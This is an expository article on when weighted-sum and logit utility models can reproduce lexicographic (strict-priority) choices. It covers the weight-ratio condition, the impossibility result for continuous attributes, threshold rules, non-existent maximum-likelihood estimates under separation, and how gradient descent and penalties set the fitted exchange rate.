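# Fitting weighted utility models to the choices of strict-priority deciders

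## Strict priorities, weighted trade-offs and what it means to fit one with the other

A strict-priority decider compares options on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only when options tie on the first. Economists and psychologists call such a person lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by first letter and then by second letter when the first is the same. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, give the example of a computer buyer who prefers Microsoft Windows to every other operating system, takes the latest Intel processor among the Windows machines, and then goes through brand, memory and disk space to break any remaining ties. For this buyer, more memory cannot make up for a different operating system.

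Analysts of choice mostly use models that give each attribute a weight, add up the weighted attributes into a single score, called utility, and predict that people will choose the option with the highest score. A gain on one attribute can then make up for a loss on another, which a strict-priority decider never allows. Weighted models still often predict strict-priority choices well. How far that success extends matters to anyone who applies such a model to choices unlike those it was fitted to. Market researchers do this when they forecast the sales of a new product, as do AI developers when they train a reward model, which gives each output of a system a single score, on people's comparisons of outputs.

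### A buyer who puts safety first

In their formal definition, Kohli and Jedidi number the attributes from 1 to m in decreasing order of importance. A decider prefers option x to option x′ if x is better on some attribute k and the two options are equal on every attribute before k. Differences on the attributes after k do not affect the preference, however large they are.

Two attributes are enough to show most of what follows from this. Suppose a factory buyer compares machines graded from 0 to 4 on safety and on output, with higher grades better. The buyer always takes the safer machine, and compares output only if the safety grades are the same. Safety is the priority attribute and output is the lower attribute. We can write each choice as a pair (a, b), where a is the chosen machine's safety grade minus the rejected machine's, and b is the same difference for output. If the buyer chooses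 a machine with safety 3 and output 1 over one with safety 2 and output 4, the choice is (1, −3). A choice agrees with the buyer's rule if a is positive, or if a is zero and b is positive.

The grades allow 25 different machines and so 300 different pairs. In 100 of these, the conflict pairs, one machine is safer and the other has the higher output. Only conflict pairs can show whether safety takes priority. Another 50 are tie pairs, which have equal safety grades, so output decides. In the remaining 150, the safer machine is at least as good on output, so any buyer who cares about safety and does not dislike output would choose it. However many of these choices an analyst collects, they don't show how the buyer handles a trade-off.

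### Weights and exchange rates

The linear utility model for the same machines is

u(A) = w × safety(A) + v × output(A),

where w and v are positive weights. For a pair with differences (a, b), the gap in utility between the two machines is wa + vb, and the model predicts the choice correctly when this gap is positive. What the model implies about trade-offs depends on the ratio w/v, the exchange rate: the number of output grades that, in the model, are worth one grade of safety. With weights of 2.5 and 1 the exchange rate is 2.5. A machine that is one grade safer then comes out ahead if it is two grades worse on output (2.5 − 2 = 0.5) and behind if it is three grades worse (2.5 − 3 = −0.5). The figure has meaning only together with the units. If the manufacturer graded output from 0 to 40 in steps of ten, the same trade-off would have an exchange rate of 25.

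In a compensatory model, a large enough gain on one attribute outweighs a loss on another. A strict-priority buyer has no finite exchange rate between attributes to estimate. In economic terms, Kohli and Jedidi write, the marginal rate of substitution (the amount of one good that a person would accept for a little less of another) is infinite under a lexicographic rule.

Not every additive model is compensatory, however, and the literature does not always make this distinction. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) reserves the word "compensatory" for additive models in which lower attributes can make up for the lack of a higher one. On scales with few steps, an analyst can choose weights so skewed that one step on an attribute outweighs the largest possible combined difference on all the attributes below it. If the buyer's weights were 5 for safety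 and 1 for output, even the full four grades of output would not offset one grade of safety, and the sum would rank the machines in the same order as the priority rule.

The required ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows quickly with the number of attributes. For yes-or-no attributes, a common choice is to halve the weight at each step down the order. With four attributes, this gives a ratio of 8 to 1. Yee and colleagues described smartphones by 16 yes-or-no features and calculated a ratio of 32,768 to 1. They doubted that any method resembling regression could handle a ratio that large.

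### From scores to probabilities

People do not always make the same choice twice, and the linear model by itself leaves no room for that. The logit model adds it by turning the gap in utility into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Two machines with equal utility each have a probability of one half of being chosen. As the utility gap grows, the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1 without reaching it. With weights of 2.5 and 1, the choice (1, −2) has a utility gap of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62, while (1, −3) has a gap of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38.

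In a logit model, the ratio of the weights therefore determines the exchange rate, and their overall size determines how consistent the choices are. Doubling the weights to 5 and 2 leaves the exchange rate at 2.5 but raises the probability of choosing (1, −2) to 0.73. At 25 and 10, that probability is above 0.99. No finite weights exactly reproduce the choices of the machine buyer, who never wavers, because even a very large utility gap leaves a small probability of the other choice.

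For two options, the logit model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players or products from paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each option's strength is exp(u), where u is its utility, dividing the numerator and denominator by A's strength gives the logit formula.

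### How weighted models met priority rules

Psychologists first used the weighted sum to describe expert judgment. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) proposed modeling a clinician's verdict on a patient as a weighted sum of the information in the file, with weights estimated by regression. One of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and the best weighted sum correlated at 0.95 with the ratings. By the time Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) surveyed the field in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, multiple regression was both a universal tool of economists and a standard model of how people draw inferences from several cues.

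Market researchers did the same with conjoint analysis, a survey method in which respondents rate or choose among product descriptions and the analyst infers how much each feature contributes. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) describes additive scoring as the traditional rule in conjoint analysis. Many discrete choice models in product design also assume additive scoring, according to *Exploring Product Solution Differences* (2016).

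Priority rules long had a poor reputation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Keeney and Raiffa's standard text on decision analysis, which dismissed lexicographic ordering as "naively simple", and point out that Keeney and Raiffa reported no test. In their own simulations, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared regression with a priority rule called Take The Best, which guesses the larger of two cities from the single most reliable cue that separates them. The priority rule did about as well. These were guesses about facts, which have right answers, so the result shows that a priority rule can be sensible but not that buyers use one.

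Kohli and Jedidi classed two-thirds of the 69 students in a laptop study as users of some lexicographic rule, but only one in five as users of the plain rule defined above. The rest of the two-thirds fitted variants of it, such as a rule that treats two brands as equal. In a study reported by Hauser and colleagues, respondents sorted vehicles by whether they would consider buying them, and independent judges concluded that 76% had used a simple rule. Not all simple rules are strict priorities, and the two figures measure different things, but they are large enough that analysts have probably often fitted weighted sums to the choices of people who were not weighing attributes against each other.

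### What "does it fit?" can mean

An analyst who says that a weighted model fits the machine buyer could be making one of three claims. The weakest is that the model reproduces the choices used to estimate its weights. A stronger claim is that it predicts holdout choices, which come from the same range of trade-offs but were not used in the estimation. The strongest is that it predicts choices outside that range. In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, Busemeyer and Wang (2000) describe a procedure for each: fitting the model after the fact, cross-validating it on a second sample from the same experimental design, and testing it on a new design using the old parameter values.

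The machine buyer shows how far the answers can differ. If the analyst has seen only pairs whose output grades differ by two or less, the tested range covers 225 of the 300 pairs. A model with weights of 2.5 and 1 reproduces the buyer's choice in all 225, so it will also predict any holdout choices drawn from them. Among the 75 pairs with larger output differences, the model gets 63 right and 12 wrong. It is wrong on every pair in which the safer machine is one grade safer and three or four grades worse on output, and these pairs account for all 12 errors.

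More data from the tested range would not have revealed this. Busemeyer and Wang prove that as a sample grows, two random halves of it converge on the same values, so in cross-validation the second half eventually tests nothing that the first did not. Holdout choices are still useful with small samples, where a model can fit chance patterns in the data. In *One-Reason Decision Making*, Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) report such a case, in which regression fitted homelessness rates best in one half of a set of 50 US cities but Take The Best predicted the other half more accurately. Both halves, however, came from the same set of cities. To test a model beyond its range, Busemeyer and Wang require new conditions in which the rival models make different predictions. A choice such as (2, −3) lies outside the buyer's tested range but would not meet this requirement, because the weighted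 model and the priority rule both predict that the buyer will choose the safer machine.

The measures of fit also differ. The hit rate is the share of choices that a model predicts correctly, here 288 out of 300, or 96%. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that they put in opposite order. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and is 0.92 for the buyer. The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the whole set of observed choices, so a correct prediction made with a probability of 0.99 counts for more than one made with 0.51. That difference does not affect the hit rate or tau. All three measures depend on which pairs the analyst includes. The model that scored 96% overall has a hit rate of 60% on the 30 conflict pairs outside the tested range.

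### Predicting choices and describing how people make them

Even a model that passed every one of these tests might misdescribe how the buyer decides. Hoffman pointed out that if a judge's ratings match X + Y, and the sum is never negative, they also match the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, because the two expressions are equal. Nobody could tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performed, if either. Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. A paramorphic model of judgment reproduces the judge's ratings but leaves open how the judge reached them.

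In one of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight test scores said that he looked for patterns, paid attention mainly to extreme scores and read some of the scales in pairs. Hoffman built a model with those features, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores reached 0.91. The comparison shows that a weighted sum's good fit to someone's judgments is only weak evidence that the person weighed the factors. It does not prove that the psychologist was wrong about how he made his ratings, and Hoffman drew only limited conclusions from one person.

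For the same reason, Yee and colleagues can grant that compensatory models often approximate consumers' choices excellently and still look for the rule behind those choices. Someone who follows a priority rule stops at the first attribute that separates the options, but someone who computes a weighted sum has to look at all of them. Researchers can observe that difference by asking people to think aloud or by recording which pieces of information they open on a screen. They cannot detect it from choices alone when the two procedures always lead to the same option, as Hoffman's two formulas do and as the priority rule and weights of 5 and 1 do for the machine buyer. Weights of 2.5 and 1 agree with the priority rule throughout the tested range but differ from it at (1, −3), so testing that one further choice would distinguish them from the rule.

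## When a weighted sum reproduces a priority order exactly

A weighted sum of safety and output matches the machine buyer's priority rule whenever one grade of safety counts for more than 4 grades of output, the largest possible difference in output. At an exchange rate of exactly 4, the model gives a machine that is one grade safer and four grades worse on output the same score as its rival, although the buyer prefers the safer machine. Kohli and Jedidi extend this comparison to any number of attributes, as long as each has finitely many levels.

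### The condition and its proof

Number the attributes from 1 to m in order of priority, and let the utility of an option x be

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ.

Two features of each attribute's scale matter. The smallest step, sₖ, is the smallest difference between neighboring levels of attribute k. The full range, Rₖ, is the difference between its highest and lowest levels. By Kohli and Jedidi's Theorem 1, u ranks the options in the priority order if and only if, for every attribute k,

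wₖsₖ > wₖ₊₁Rₖ₊₁ + … + wₘRₘ.

The smallest improvement on an attribute has to be worth more than the largest possible combined loss on all the attributes below it. Nothing comes below the last attribute, so its weight only has to be positive.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose the priority rule ranks option x above option x′, and let k be the first attribute on which they differ. The attributes before k add nothing to the utility gap. On attribute k, x leads by at least the smallest step, which is worth at least wₖsₖ. On each later attribute, x trails by at most the full range, so its total loss there is at most the right-hand side of the condition. The gain therefore exceeds the loss, and u(x) is greater than u(x′). This covers every pair of different options, because the priority rule always ranks one above the other.

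The condition is also necessary. Suppose it fails for attribute k, and consider two options that are equal on every attribute before k. The first option is better on k by the smallest step, but it has the worst level on every later attribute, while the second has the best. The priority rule favors the first option, but its utility minus the second's equals the left-hand side of the condition minus the right-hand side. If this difference is zero, the model ties the two options, and if it is negative, the model ranks the second higher. Kohli and Jedidi's printed proof omits this step. Both halves of the proof assume the condition, so they establish only that it is sufficient.

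The second argument works only if the hardest pair can occur. If no manufacturer sells a very safe machine with very low output, smaller weights may be enough for the machines on the market. Similarly, weights of 2.5 and 1 made no errors in the buyer's tested range because output never differed by more than two grades there, so any exchange rate above 2 would have worked. A strict-priority decider's choices over finitely many levels are always separable, meaning that some set of weights predicts all of them without error.

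### Yes-or-no attributes

If every attribute is either present (1) or absent (0), the smallest step and the full range are both 1. The condition then becomes

wₖ > wₖ₊₁ + … + wₘ,

so each weight must exceed the sum of all the weights after it. The psychologists Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved this case in 2002, and gave the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on as an example. These weights work because the terms after any one of them never quite add up to it. After 1/2, for instance, the sums run 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, and always fall short of 1/2 by the last term. An option with only the first of three features scores 1/2, and one with only the other two scores 3/8.

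Gigerenzer and colleagues use the result to explain when the priority rule Take The Best can match a linear model. If the weights of a linear model have this property and fall in the same order as the rule's cues, the model and the rule make the same predictions. So no linear model can be more accurate than Take The Best when the best weights have this property. They found such weights in four of 20 real data sets, which included house prices, rainfall and school dropout rates. Any similarity in accuracy on the other 16 must have another explanation.

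The yes-or-no case also covers buyers who prioritize particular levels rather than whole attributes. One of Kohli and Jedidi's respondents ranked Dell laptops above all others, then looked at price, and then preferred Compaq to an unknown brand. No strict order of the two attributes describes this, because brand comes both before and after price. But if there are only two prices, we can treat "Dell", "low price" and "Compaq" as three separate features with weights of 4, 2 and 1. A high-priced Dell then scores 4 and still beats a low-priced Compaq, which scores 3.

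### Weights of 25, 5 and 1

Suppose the machine buyer adds a third attribute, quietness, and uses it to choose between machines that are equal on safety and output. All three grades run from 0 to 4, so each attribute has a smallest step of 1 and a full range of 4. Weights of 25 for safety, 5 for output and 1 for quietness meet the condition. One grade of output is worth 5, more than the 4 that a full range of quietness can add. One grade of safety is worth 25, more than the 24 (5 × 4 + 1 × 4) that output and quietness can add combined. A machine with grades of 3, 0 and 0 scores 75 and beats one with grades of 2, 4 and 4, which scores 74.

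These weights turn each machine's grades into a three-digit number in base 5. Each of the 125 possible machines gets a different score from 0 to 124, in the buyer's order of preference. The base can also change from digit to digit. Kohli and Jedidi mention hours, minutes and seconds, for which the weights are 3,600, 60 and 1. A period with more hours is always longer, because the minutes and seconds add at most 3,599 seconds, which is less than an hour.

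A change of scale can break the match even if the buyer's rule stays the same. Suppose a new generation of machines extends the output scale to 10. A machine that is one grade safer than its rival but six grades worse on output gains 25 points and loses 30, so the model ranks it lower, although the buyer would still choose it. To restore the match, the weight on safety must exceed 5 × 10 + 4 = 54.

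The model also fails if the output scale stays the same but the manufacturer starts awarding half grades for safety. Half a safety grade adds 12.5 and losing three output grades subtracts 15, so the model can rank the safer machine lower, while the buyer takes the safer machine however small the difference. The weight on safety now has to exceed 48, because half of it must exceed 24. Half grades for quietness would have made no difference, because quietness doesn't have to outweigh any lower attribute and its full range is still 4.

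### How quickly the weights grow

In this scheme, each additional attribute with five levels multiplies the top weight by 5. With ten such attributes, the first weight is 5⁹ = 1,953,125 times the last. These are the smallest whole-number weights that reproduce the priority order when the last weight is 1. Fractional weights can lower this ratio only slightly, since it must still be greater than 1,562,500. Yee and colleagues' 16 smartphone features required a much smaller ratio because each had only two levels.

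Unevenly spaced levels can also increase the required ratio between weights. In an example from Kohli and Jedidi, the three levels of each attribute have the values 0, 10 and 99. The full range is 9.9 times the smallest step, so the second of the three weights has to be more than 9.9 times the third. If the values were 0, 1 and 2, it would only have to be more than twice the third.

### Why the weights do not measure strength of preference

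The condition sets a minimum for each weight relative to those below it, but no maximum. Weights of 1,000, 10 and 1 rank the 125 machines in the same order as 25, 5 and 1. The exchange rate between safety and output is 100 with the first set and 5 with the second. Both sets describe the same buyer, so neither rate measures how much more the buyer cares about safety.

Choices reveal more about the exchange rate of a buyer who does trade off attributes. Suppose a second buyer accepts a loss of two output grades for one grade of safety but refuses a loss of three. That buyer's exchange rate must lie between 2 and 3, and choices among machines with finer grades would narrow the interval. The strict-priority buyer accepts any loss of output for a grade of safety, so each conflict pair gives only a lower bound on the exchange rate. An estimation method that returns a single exchange rate for this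 buyer must therefore rely partly on something other than the choices.

The spacing of levels within an attribute is just as arbitrary. Kohli and Jedidi describe a second scoring system in which each level has twice the value of the one before. For the machines, this would give the five grades values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with weights of 1,024, 32 and 1. Improving safety from grade 3 to grade 4 adds eight times as much utility as improving it from grade 0 to grade 1. With the original grades and weights of 25, 5 and 1, the two improvements add the same amount, yet both systems produce the same ranking.

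A utility function is ordinal if only the ranking it produces has meaning, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences do too. A weighted sum that represents strict priorities is ordinal, so Kohli and Jedidi warn against reading its terms as part-worths, the amounts that individual features add to a product's utility. An analyst could compute 25 / (25 + 5 + 1) and conclude that "safety accounts for 81% of the decision", but that figure has no basis in this buyer's preferences. Weights of 1,000, 10 and 1 produce the same ranking, and with them the calculation gives 99%.

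### Continuous attributes

Half grades of safety require a weight above 48, quarter grades one above 96, and so on. If safety can vary continuously, it has no smallest step, and no finite weight is large enough. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that no function that gives each option a real number, whether a weighted sum or anything else, can represent strict priorities over two continuous attributes. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) gives the argument in a more general form. For the machine buyer, the argument goes as follows.

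Suppose there were such a function, u. For each safety level r, consider two machines with safety r, one with output 1 and the other with output 2. The buyer prefers the second, so u(r, 2) is greater than u(r, 1), and the numbers between them form an interval of positive length. Now take a higher safety level, s. The buyer prefers a machine with safety s and output 1 to one with safety r and output 2, so the whole interval for s lies above the interval for r. The intervals for different safety levels therefore never overlap.

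Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, and these intervals don't overlap, so each contains a different one. But the fractions are countable, meaning they can all be put in a numbered list. No such list can include every real number, so there are more safety levels than fractions. The function u therefore cannot exist.

The proof uses a continuum of safety levels but only two levels of output. A continuous priority attribute therefore rules out a utility function even if the lower attribute is only a yes or no. In the reverse case, a utility function does exist. Kohli and Jedidi point out that if safety comes in whole numbers and output can be anything from 0 up to but not including 1, the two can be added. In a score of 3.62, the 3 is the safety grade and the .62 is the output.

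In an intermediate case, a utility function exists but no weighted sum reproduces the priority order. If both attributes could take any fraction as a value, safety would still have no smallest step, so no weight would be large enough, but the number of possible machines would be countable. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, notes that a utility scale always exists for countably many options if preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Strict priorities are always transitive.

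Kohli and Jedidi think that treating attributes as having finitely many values loses little in practice, because prices stop at the smallest unit of currency and instruments measure weight or acceleration only to a certain precision. This makes it possible again for a weighted sum to reproduce the priority order, but the weights can still be enormous. Suppose a buyer compares prices to the cent and looks at output, graded from 0 to 4, only when the prices are equal. Saving one cent must then be worth more than four grades of output, so if the weight on output is 1 per grade, the weight on price must be greater than 400 per dollar.

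Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, draw the same conclusion for machine learning, where researchers usually call a utility function a reward function. They add that splitting the score into several reward functions helps only if there are enough of them. For example, a strict order over three continuous attributes cannot be reduced to a strict order over two reward functions.

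### When small differences do not count

Few people would choose one option over another because of a one-cent difference in price. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, ask who would give up a much better neighborhood to save a few dollars on a house, even if price mattered most to them. A more plausible rule ignores small differences in the priority attribute and compares the options on the next attribute. The effect on the weighted sum depends on which differences count as small.

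A buyer may sort the levels into fixed classes. For example, a laptop buyer might regard all amounts of memory above some limit as equally good. Kohli and Jedidi call this rule satisficing. A weighted sum can still represent it. The analyst gives every level in a class the same value and applies the condition to the classes.

The buyer may instead ignore any difference up to a certain size, wherever on the scale it occurs. Tversky gives the example of an employer who regards intelligence as far more important than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores are no more than three points apart, the employer treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder, and it can produce circular preferences.

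Suppose the machine buyer ignores safety differences of one grade. Machine A has a safety grade of 2 and an output grade of 4, machine B has 3 and 3, and machine C has 4 and 2. The buyer prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the safety grades are only one apart and the first machine has the higher output. But C is two grades safer than A, so the buyer prefers C to A. No utility function can score A above B, B above C and C above A, however many levels there are and whatever the weights. Fixed classes can't cause this cycle, because two machines in the same class as a third are also in the same class as each other.

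A weighted sum can match at most two of these three choices, and only if it gives output more weight than safety. If it gives safety more weight, it matches only the choice of C over A, so on these three pairs alone, the model that fits better reverses the buyer's priorities.

The problem remains even when the choices are somewhat inconsistent. In an example by Hüyük and colleagues, the decider ignores differences up to about 1 and sometimes makes the opposite choice. Three options with values of (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) still form a cycle, with each more likely than not to be chosen over the next. A logit model with a single utility function cannot produce this cycle, because the option with the higher utility is always more likely to be chosen.

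Circular preferences between pairs also do not determine what the buyer would choose from all three machines. Manzini and Mariotti propose that deciders eliminate options one attribute at a time. On safety, C eliminates A but not B. If the buyer notices every difference in output, B then beats C and is chosen, even though the buyer would choose A over B without C. Manzini and Mariotti also prove that, with no limit on the number of criteria, threshold rules can generate any pattern of choices between pairs from a countable set. Choices between pairs can therefore test a threshold rule only if the researcher specifies the attributes in advance.

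Tversky tested whether people's choices are transitive in an experiment with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a disc rather than numbers, which made small differences hard to judge. He expected them to choose by prize between neighboring gambles and by probability between the two extremes. Eight of 18 students showed signs of this pattern in a first session, and he then gave these eight every pair 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose each gamble over the next in at least 75% of trials, but chose the first over the last in only 15%. Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five of the eight.

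He set out to show that such cycles can occur, not to measure how common they are, and he selected the participants and gambles to produce them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that the result remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. In later experiments, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a threshold rule for choosing between gambles.

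Cycles are probably uncommon, then, but their absence is weak evidence against thresholds, because they appear only when the options have the right spacing. In a separate comparison with 36 students, Tversky found cycles in the choices of 13 with his original gambles, but only six when he doubled the differences in probability between neighboring gambles.

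## What estimation does with a strict-priority decider's choices

Someone who already knew the machine buyer's rule worked out the weights of 25, 5 and 1 that reproduce its priorities. An analyst usually has only the choices and uses a statistical method to estimate the weights from them. Many sets of weights fit error-free priority choices perfectly, and the set the method returns depends on the selection of pairs and the method's settings, not on anything about the buyer.

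### Three kinds of choice

Suppose the analyst compares machines only on safety and output and observes equal numbers of three kinds of choice. In (1, 4), the chosen machine is one grade safer and four grades better on output. In (1, −4), it is one grade safer but four grades worse on output, the hardest conflict pair the scales allow. In (0, 1), the machines are equally safe and the buyer chooses the one that is a grade better on output.

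A weight w on safety and a weight v on output predict all three choices if v is positive and w is more than four times v. The choices are therefore separable, and an exchange rate w/v of 5 predicts them as well as one of 17 or 1,000.

### Why the likelihood has no maximum

Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the weights that give the observed choices the highest probability. With one choice of each kind and weights of 5 and 1, the utility gaps are 9, 1 and 1. The logit model then gives the choices probabilities of 0.9999, 0.73 and 0.73, and their product, the likelihood, is 0.53. Doubling both weights raises the likelihood to 0.78, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 0.9999.

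Since all three gaps are positive, scaling up the weights in the same proportion widens every gap and raises every probability. The likelihood approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite weights maximize it. The likelihood also approaches 1 if the analyst starts from weights of 25 and 1 and scales them up, so it is no basis for preferring an exchange rate of 5 to one of 25.

Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, gave the general result. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, summarize it using three types of data:

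- Complete separation: some set of weights gives every observed choice a positive utility gap.
- Quasi-complete separation: no weights do that, but some weights that are not all zero leave every gap at zero or above.
- Overlap: all weights other than zero get at least one choice wrong.

A finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists only if the data overlap. This theorem covers any yes-or-no outcome, not just choices between products. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, illustrate complete separation with a medical sample in which everyone infected is older than 25 and everyone else is younger. The sample puts no upper limit on how steeply the risk of infection rises at 25.

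Quasi-complete separation occurs if the buyer is strict about safety but careless about output. Suppose the buyer chooses the machine with lower output in one tie pair in ten. No weights predict every choice, but putting all the weight on safety gives the tie pairs a gap of zero and the other pairs a positive gap, so there is still no finite maximum. The output weight settles at about 2.2, which matches the 90% frequency of the better choice in tie pairs, while the safety weight grows without limit. The infinite exchange rate is correct for this buyer. In general, the safety weight cannot have a finite estimate unless the buyer chooses the less safe machine at least once.

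However, separable choices are not evidence of strict priorities. A buyer with a true exchange rate of 2.5 would reverse the second choice, taking four extra grades of output over one grade of safety. Output alone would then predict all three choices, and the buyer would look like someone who puts output first. Even random choices can be separable if there are few of them. Candès and Sur cite Thomas Cover's result that, in large data sets, coin-flip choices are almost certainly separable once there are more than half as many attributes as observations. They prove that separation takes fewer attributes per observation when the choices do depend on the attributes.

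Software differs in how it handles a likelihood with no maximum. According to SAS's manual page *The LOGSELECT Procedure*, the procedure reports complete separation if the fitted model predicts every observation correctly. It detects quasi-complete separation from very large variances of the estimates, a check SAS describes as less foolproof. In a UCLA example with eight separable observations, another SAS procedure prints a warning that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, but still reports the weights from its last iteration. An analyst who overlooks the warning could compute an exchange rate from those weights, but its value would depend on when the program stopped.

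### Where gradient descent leads

Many machine learning systems fit a logit model by gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that most reduces the log loss. The log loss is the sum, over all observed choices, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each choice. On separable data the weights grow without bound, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that their proportions converge to those of the largest-margin weights.

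The largest-margin weights are those with the largest minimum utility gap among all weights of the same length, √(w² + v²). Equivalently, they are the shortest weights that give every choice a utility gap of at least 1. For the machine buyer, the tie pairs require v to be at least 1. The hardest conflict pairs require w − 4v to be at least 1, so w must be at least 5. The largest-margin weights are therefore w = 5 and v = 1.

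Gradient descent finds them because of how each choice affects a step. A choice moves the weights in the direction of its own attribute differences, by an amount proportional to 1 minus the probability the model currently gives it. As the weights grow, that amount shrinks roughly exponentially with the size of the gap, so eventually only the choices with the smallest gaps matter. At weights of 5 and 1, these are (1, −4) and (0, 1), which both have a gap of 1, while (1, 4) has a gap of 9. The steps stay in the proportion 5 to 1 when the two remaining pairs contribute in the proportion 5 to 21, because 5 × (1, −4) + 21 × (0, 1) = (5, 1).

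If the output difference in the first two pairs is R grades instead of four, the same calculation gives a safety weight of R + 1 and an output weight of 1. The exchange rate is then R + 1 because the analyst showed the buyer output differences of up to R. The buyer would have made the same choices at any R. The exchange rate also depends on the tie pairs. If R is four and the output grades in the tie pairs differ by four instead of one, an output weight of 0.25 is enough to give those pairs a gap of 1. The safety weight then only has to be 2, so the exchange rate rises from 5 to 8.

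With quietness as a third attribute, an analyst could observe the hardest choice at each level of the order: (1, −4, −4), (0, 1, −4) and (0, 0, 1). The largest-margin weights are then again 25, 5 and 1, so gradient descent can recover a complete priority order if the data include the hardest choice at each level.

If the analyst leaves out the tie pairs and fits only (1, 4) and (1, −4), the largest-margin weights become 1 for safety and 0 for output. The output weight is 0 because the buyer chose the safer machine both when it had higher output and when it had lower output. These weights correctly imply that no gain in output makes up for a loss of safety, but they cannot predict a choice between equally safe machines. If the analyst observed only (1, −4), the largest-margin weights would be in the proportion 1 to −4, as if the buyer disliked output.

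### How long the convergence takes

Gradient descent approaches these limits slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost all separable data sets, the distance from the largest-margin proportions shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps. With one choice of each kind, a step size of 0.1 and initial weights of zero, the first step gives an exchange rate of 2, at which the model gets (1, −4) wrong. The exchange rate rises past 15 within about 30 steps, then falls back toward 5, reaching about 5.4 after 10,000 steps and 5.13 after ten million. Two analysts with the same data and model could therefore report quite different exchange rates because one trained for longer.

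The limit can also depend on the algorithm. In one of Soudry and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent converged to the largest-margin weights, but the widely used optimizer Adam did not, even though it predicted every training example correctly.

As the weights grow, the model's predicted probabilities also move closer to 0 and 1. If a holdout set contains even one choice that the largest-margin weights get wrong, longer training keeps raising the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, and the holdout loss eventually rises without limit. The hit rate need not fall. In an image-recognition network that Soudry and colleagues trained, the holdout loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. An analyst who stopped training when the holdout loss began to rise would get smaller weights and, for data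 like the machine buyer's, possibly a different exchange rate.

### What a penalty adds

Analysts often avoid infinite weights by adding a penalty for large ones. A common penalty is a constant multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. With a penalty, the best solution is always finite, but it depends on the constant. The table gives the result for one choice of each kind.

| Penalty constant | Safety weight | Output weight | Exchange rate |
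|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.154 | 14.5 |
| 0.005 | 6.58 | 0.98 | 6.7 |
| 0.0005 | 15.0 | 2.70 | 5.5 |

Only the fit with the heaviest penalty makes a wrong prediction, on (1, −4). The other four fits predict every choice correctly, with exchange rates from 5.5 to 14.5. As the penalty approaches zero, the exchange rate approaches the largest-margin value of 5. Soudry and colleagues credit the general form of this result to Rosset and others, and add that the fit generally does not give the largest-margin weights if the penalty stays above zero.

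The exchange rate first rises and then falls as the penalty gets lighter. A very heavy penalty keeps both weights close to zero, where all the choices have about the same influence. The effects of (1, 4) and (1, −4) on the output weight then nearly cancel, and the tie pair keeps that weight fairly large relative to the safety weight. With a moderate penalty, keeping the output weight small widens the gap in (1, −4) with the least added penalty, even though it leaves the tie pair close to even. At a constant of 0.05, the fitted probability of the buyer's choice in the tie pair is only 0.54. With a light penalty, the output weight can be larger because the safety weight can grow enough to offset it.

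Adding data has the same effect as reducing the penalty constant, because the log loss grows with the number of choices and the penalty does not. Observing ten choices of each kind is equivalent to observing one of each and dividing the constant by ten. At a constant of 0.05, one choice of each kind gives an exchange rate of 14.5, ten of each give 6.7 and a hundred of each give 5.5. Every additional choice was consistent with strict priority, but an analyst could mistake the falling exchange rate for growing evidence that the buyer is more willing to give up safety.

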